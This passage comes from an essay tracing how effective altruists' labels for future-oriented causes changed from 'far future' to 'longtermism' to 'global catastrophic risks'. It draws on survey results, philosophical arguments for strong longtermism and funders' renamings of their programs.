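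The new terms sorted grants by the reason for making them, while the older program names had sorted them by subject. Open Philanthropy said that reducing global catastrophic risks looked like some of the most promising long-termist work, but that a case could also be made for promoting international peace and cooperation. The prospect of long-termist work receiving half the money also suggests a change in belief. In 2014 Karnofsky had given only limited weight to Bostrom's argument. In 2018 a commenter on *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it*, which complained about the movement's priorities, noted that Karnofsky now put much more weight on the value of improving the long-term future.

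The EA Survey changed its vocabulary more gradually. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* listed AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks as four separate options. The analysts afterwards combined the four into a "Long-Term Future" category. They acknowledged that its boundaries were unclear, because concern for the long term might also lead someone to choose climate change, animal welfare or better decision-making. The combined category had more support than any of its parts, but still much less than global poverty.

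The following year's survey included a direct question about the category. Dullaghan (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, reported that 40.8% of the 2,024 people who answered, or about 826, picked "Long Term Future / Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction" when they had to choose one of five broad causes. The others were global poverty, animal welfare, meta work and "other". The option's name combined the phrase the reader had requested in 2017 with the terms critics had preferred, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 826 were endorsing a view about future generations and how many simply wanted to prevent catastrophes.

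The result depended heavily on the form of the question. When the same survey asked people to rate narrower causes, global poverty came first, and it stayed ahead even after Dullaghan combined the four risk options. The broad option did better partly because it drew people whose favorite cause was not listed separately. It was chosen by 46% of those who had rated climate change a top priority and 35% of those who had rated cause prioritization a top priority. The 40.8% also does not show how much support had grown since 2017, because the 2017 figure came from a rating question, in which about 26% gave top priority to AI or the non-AI far future.

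A question about changes of mind gives better evidence of growth. Among respondents, 42% said they now prioritized a different cause from the one they favored when they first got involved. Of those who switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and just over half chose the long-term future in the forced choice. These answers depend on memory and leave out anyone who had quit the movement, but they agree with what Hurford and Barnett found when they matched individual responses from 2015 and 2017.

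The two survey reports also show the second change of name. In 2018 the summary said that more involved groups tended to favor "AI and Long-Term Future causes". A year later an almost identical sentence used "longtermist causes" instead.

80,000 Hours put the new word in the title of an existing article. Its *Why our impact in millions of years could be what most matters* (2017) has the same one-sentence summary as *Longtermism* (Todd, 2017), whose subtitle is "the moral significance of future generations". The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism*, is subtitled "a call to protect future generations" and includes thanks to Todd for writing a previous version. The claim has softened a little. In the text that Madan reposted, the future was "our key, but not only, moral concern", while in the current article, improving the future is among the most important things people can do.

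### Where "far future" survived

In the summer of 2018, people who were unhappy with the movement's direction were still saying "far future". *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* lists 13.5 hours of talks on far-future causes and 5.5 on near-future ones at that year's EA Global, the movement's main conference. It also divides the same 19 hours by subject, with 11.5 on existential risk, 4.5 on animals and 3 on global poverty. The far-future total is two hours larger than the existential-risk total, presumably because it includes talks on animal welfare in the far future. The author, addressed as Joey in a comment, said that some leaders in poverty work no longer attended, and worried that the imbalance would grow as people with other priorities dropped out.

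The conference's curator put AI and other catastrophic risks at 25% of the talks, animals at 21%, and global health and development at 14%. These figures differ from Joey's partly because the curator included talks on policy, on the movement itself and on other topics, while Joey left out general talks that could have been about any cause. But risks still make up only about 42% of the curator's combined total for risks, animals and global health, compared with 61% of Joey's hours. The two must also have classified some talks differently, or the talks on risk may have been longer.

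Supporters also used the old phrase. One commenter who was "focused on the far future" was glad that the movement had "near future EAs", because their work made the movement look good. Dullaghan's report on the 2019 survey still contrasts people alive today with those "in the far future". Even Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) explains longtermism as a particular concern that "the far future goes well".

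At an unknown date, someone changed the wording of the LessWrong copy of Muehlhauser's 2013 guide. It now calls the third focus area "The Long-Term Future" and uses that phrase throughout, but the comments beneath it still quote a sentence about people who could populate "the far future". The EA Forum copy, posted by lukeprog, keeps the old heading and the "therefore" that Muehlhauser removed from the LessWrong version after Mannino objected. Anyone who reads only the LessWrong copy could easily conclude that the movement called the cause "long-term future" from the start.

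## From a cause to a moral view: what the new label changed, 2019 to 2026

"Longtermism" names a claim, whereas "far future" named a group of beneficiaries and a list of projects meant to help them. People can therefore accept the claim, reject it, or accept one of the weaker versions that MacAskill set out in 2019. Those who accept the claim can also be called longtermists, whatever they work on.

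A person can support work to prevent human extinction without being a longtermist. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 of them in expectation, at $1,250 each. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at about $4,000 in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. A donor who gave no weight to future people would therefore still choose to fund extinction prevention over bed nets. Counting 100 trillion future people as well would lower the cost to about ten cents a life, but it would not change the donor's choice.

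The example depends heavily on the 0.01. Greaves and MacAskill's own cautious figure for AI is ten times less favorable. They suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that comes to $12,500 per present life saved, about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. At that cost, a donor would need to care about future people to choose this spending over bed nets. So whether someone has to be a longtermist to work on preventing extinction depends largely on how much it costs to reduce the risk.

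Nobody knows how much it costs to save a present life by reducing the risk. In the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a post from late 2025, one researcher estimated about $9,000, using the more optimistic of two calculations. Another commenter replied that even a $26 billion project, as expensive as the Manhattan Project, would save lives at $325 each if it cut the risk by one percentage point. The researcher conceded that any such calculation has to be "a little vibes-based", because there is little evidence about how much a given project would reduce the risk.

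Longtermists can also work on something other than extinction, such as political institutions or moral values. 80,000 Hours stresses that people cannot work out how best to help the future from longtermism alone. For some people, however, whether preventing extinction is good at all depends on longtermism. Another commenter on the 2025 post noted that some effective altruists expect the near future to contain more suffering than happiness, because of farmed and wild animals. These people would have to welcome an early extinction unless they also valued what might come later.

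### Strong longtermism

Philosophers kept the phrase "far future" when they stated the new view. Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as the view that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future. By "the far future" they mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as a hundred years from now.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" defends one thesis about value and another about duty. The thesis about value, called axiological, covers only the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society or a donor spends money on doing good, or which career someone chooses. It holds that in those decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and benefits the far future much more than the near future.

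The argument compares the most good anyone can do for the near future and for the far future. Suppose the best option for the near future is worth 1 unit there, and another option is worth 10 units to the far future without harming the near future. The best option overall must then be worth at least 10, and any option at least 90% as good must be worth at least 9. Since no option can do more than 1 unit of good for the near future, at least 8 of those 9 must come from the far future. The tenfold gap itself is harder to establish, and Greaves and MacAskill support it with estimates of the future population and of how far spending can reduce existential risk.

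Greaves and MacAskill's deontic thesis, the one about duty, is that people ought to choose one of these options. This does not follow automatically, because under many moral theories people need not always do the most good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that any plausible theory becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. In wartime, for instance, people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. They say people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral prohibition applies. A donor choosing where to give money already set aside for charity is in that position. They do not think the argument justifies atrocities, because prohibitions on those are much harder to override.

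Some philosophers object that tiny benefits to each of very many people cannot add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton in the Second World War could have had a duty to fight, although one more soldier made almost no difference to any particular person. They admit in a footnote that the soldier, unlike someone who puts the far future first, might not have been passing up a chance to save many identified people. That weakens the reply, since much of the critics' worry is that people who need help now will be neglected.

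Greaves and MacAskill see three weak points in their argument about value: its cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance of long-run effects, and its reliance on small probabilities of enormous benefits.

### How far the argument reaches

The standard argument for longtermism proves less than many longtermists believe, according to Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. If it works, it shows that philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. Greaves and Tarsney call this minimal longtermism. Expansive longtermism adds three claims:

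- There are many different ways to greatly improve the far future.
- Effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every decision.
- Both claims would probably hold for decades, even if the world spent more than half its output on the far future.

Whether "longtermism" is a useful word depends partly on the claim that there are many ways to help. Greaves and Tarsney write that if reducing technological risks were the only good way to help the far future, it would be just as true and more informative to say that those risks matter most. The word "longtermism" could then make hopeless projects look better by grouping them with a valuable one. Outside risk reduction, they found two fairly promising ways to help: investing money for later philanthropists to spend, and promoting the settlement of space. They were very uncertain about improving values or institutions, because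 people have been trying to change those in competing directions for thousands of years and nothing obvious would make an improvement last.

Defenders of longtermism can extend it to nearly every decision by appealing to small indirect effects. Someone who eats a nutritious breakfast may work a little better, which may slightly raise economic growth, which may slightly alter the course of civilization. If the future is big enough, that effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney found this argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows what numbers to put into it.

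To calculate how much the world should spend on existential risk, Greaves and Tarsney assumed that doubling the money spent on a problem halves the value of the next dollar, and that the world currently spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of its output, on existential risk. If an extra dollar spent there does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to people in extreme poverty, the ideal level of spending is less than 1% of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal is about 71%. They have the impression that longtermists disagree this widely. One longtermist could therefore want a small change to public budgets while another wants the whole economy reorganized.

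### A new name for existential risk?

In 2017, a reader of the EA Survey dismissed "long-term future" as branding. About eight years later, a critic on the EA Forum made a fuller version of this complaint about "longtermism". The critic asked for one promising longtermist project that someone had proposed as a longtermist idea after the word appeared in 2017, that people could act on soon, and that nobody would want anyway for the sake of the present.

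The critic did not count preventing existential catastrophes, because the philosopher Derek Parfit had discussed in 1984 the future lives that extinction would prevent, and Bostrom had written about existential risk in 2002. The critic also rejected the other candidates, arguing that people have always pursued economic growth and moral progress, and that space settlement can wait a century. The critic's objections to a charitable fund that grew for 500 years were that it would end up with an unacceptable share of society's wealth, and that the proposal does not specify what the money is for.

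One commenter replied that people often name an idea long after they start using it, so there was no reason to exclude existential risk, and that an old idea can still be neglected. Another thought a moral view could be valuable without any new projects if it gave people a better perspective on existing ones, but doubted that longtermism did that well. A third cited Muehlhauser's 2013 guide to show how old the concern was, saying it listed "The Long-Term Future" among its focus areas. The original heading was "the far future", so this commenter had presumably read the altered copy on LessWrong. The critic agreed that the idea was old, and wanted its promoters to be more open about that.

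The test is too strict for a moral view, which can change how much people spend on a problem without suggesting a new one. It also excludes, by design, nearly everything in Greaves and Tarsney's minimal longtermism. But the critic has a point against anyone who presented longtermism as a new discovery, since effective altruists already listed most of its projects in 2013.

### "Longtermist" as a survey category

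The EA Survey had the same ambiguity. Its earlier analyses classed AI, biosecurity, nuclear war and other existential risks as "longtermist" causes, and global poverty and mental health as "neartermist" ones. A reader objected that longtermism is a reason for choosing a cause, and that people might work on nuclear war or pandemics to protect those alive today, or on economic growth to benefit later generations. The reader also feared that the labels would entrench divisions in the movement.

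One of the researchers answered that support for these causes did cluster together, that effective altruists already used the two words, and that nobody had an obviously better pair. The team had scored how strongly each person favored the longtermist cluster over the other. This score correlated at 0.457 with agreement that the long-term future matters most, which is fairly strong for a single survey question. But support for low-probability, high-impact projects predicted the score about equally well. The researcher suspected that beliefs about evidence divided people more than attitudes toward the future did, which somewhat supports the reader's objection.

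The 2024 EA Survey team did not class any cause as longtermist, but they asked respondents to divide the movement's resources among several categories, including "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". On average, respondents gave that category about 35%, compared with 37% for near-term work on humans and 24% for near-term work on animals. As with the broad option in the 2019 survey, the category's name makes it impossible to tell how much of the 35% came from concern for distant generations.

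Another question, which came closer to testing the view itself, asked whether people agreed that, for anyone trying to do good, nothing matters more than how our actions affect the very long run. Respondents were neutral on average, with one group agreeing and another disagreeing. Average agreement had fallen only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale since 2022. Over the same two years, AI rose to tie with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. People who agreed with the statement still tended to rate AI higher, but the growth in support for AI did not come from growing belief in longtermism. A more likely explanation is that many effective altruists now expect dangerous AI within their own lifetimes.

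### From "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks"

Funders changed their labels too. When Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to co-CEO, it renamed his "near-termist" portfolio "Global Health and Wellbeing", partly because the new name described what the work was trying to achieve. By late 2023 it had also dropped "longtermism" from the name of its group working on global catastrophic risks capacity building, which it says was formerly "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". The Longtermism Fund, which it had helped to promote, became the Emerging Challenges Fund.

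That June, Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team, had argued in *EA and Longtermism* (2023) for relying less on the word "longtermism". She wrote that people recruiting others to prevent catastrophes did not always need to win them over to effective altruism or longtermism first. She thought that if longtermists lost their memories and then heard that existential risks might be imminent, they would be unlikely to decide that philosophy was the best way to find help.

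That November, Barnes (2023) objected to the new names in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, under the heading *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*. Barnes guessed that organizations were making the change almost entirely for public relations, and feared that it would hide important distinctions. A disaster that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody are both global catastrophes, but for a longtermist the second is far worse if survivors of the first could rebuild. Avoiding catastrophe also does nothing to turn a mediocre future into an excellent one. And Barnes thought it somewhat deceptive to recruit people for one reason while privately acting on another.

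Zabel replied that the change of label was not mostly about public relations, and that the argument dated from a memo written in July 2022. Since then, the prospect of advanced AI arriving sooner had made Zabel favor "global catastrophic risk" more strongly. Zabel still considered "longtermism" useful for what it refers to, but thought people had been applying it too broadly. A researcher at Giving What We Can said the charity wanted a name that suited donors with different motives, including those who only wanted to protect people alive today. Someone working on technical AI safety said that they were not a longtermist and that the new name described people like them. These replies make Barnes's guess look too sweeping, although two of the three came from staff at organizations that had changed their labels.

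One forum user, JWS, went further and declared longtermism "dead" as a driving idea for effective altruism, while warning that this was a biased personal view. The claim, made in a July 2024 answer to the question *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed*, overstates what happened. In *Essays on Longtermism*, a 30-chapter Oxford University Press volume, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define the view almost exactly as MacAskill does. 80,000 Hours still explains and defends longtermism by name, though it now emphasizes that preventing extinction also helps people alive today.

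The retreat is clearest in the names of programs and funds. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) renamed "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" as "Navigating Transformative AI". The old name had led some people to think the funder opposed AI or technology in general, and it left out work on achieving AI's benefits. The funder also wanted a shorter name that described its goal. The update did not mention longtermism, and the funder kept its priorities the same.

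The organization's name change soon afterwards is no evidence either way. Coefficient Giving's *the story behind our new name* explains that it had begun to serve many donors after working mainly for Good Ventures. Most of its work on catastrophic risks now falls under Navigating Transformative AI and a fund for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. A third fund, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, supports work that spans different risks. It defines a global catastrophic risk as a threat of "severe or even irreversible harm" to people worldwide, so the category includes both disasters humanity could recover from and ones it could not.

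### Making a surviving future better

MacAskill has meanwhile moved toward the part of longtermism that labels about catastrophe don't cover. His essay series *Better Futures* (2025) distinguishes Surviving, the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, how good the future will be if it does. This distinction develops the idea behind Beckstead's smaller trajectory changes.

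Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best one feasible. Removing all the risk would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, for an expected gain of 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise its value by 90 percentage points, for an expected gain of 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

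MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, but they measure only the size of the two problems. He is less sure that anyone can make progress on Flourishing, so he ranks it roughly level with Surviving. His suggestions include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on, and deciding how to govern space and what rights digital beings should have. He would aim for "viatopia", a state from which society could steer itself toward the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be, and does not want anyone to commit to a particular utopia now.

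The moral view probably makes the most practical difference here. The late-2025 post that urged people to talk less about longtermism made an exception for work like MacAskill's, which it said probably does need longtermism to count as a key priority. Even then, the post argued, people would learn more by asking which actions have lasting and predictable effects than by debating the view in general. One commenter expected the view to matter more in a few decades. By then, governments and others concerned with the present may have taken the cheap opportunities to reduce existential risk, leaving longtermists with stranger projects, such as keeping space settlers from spreading wild animal suffering.
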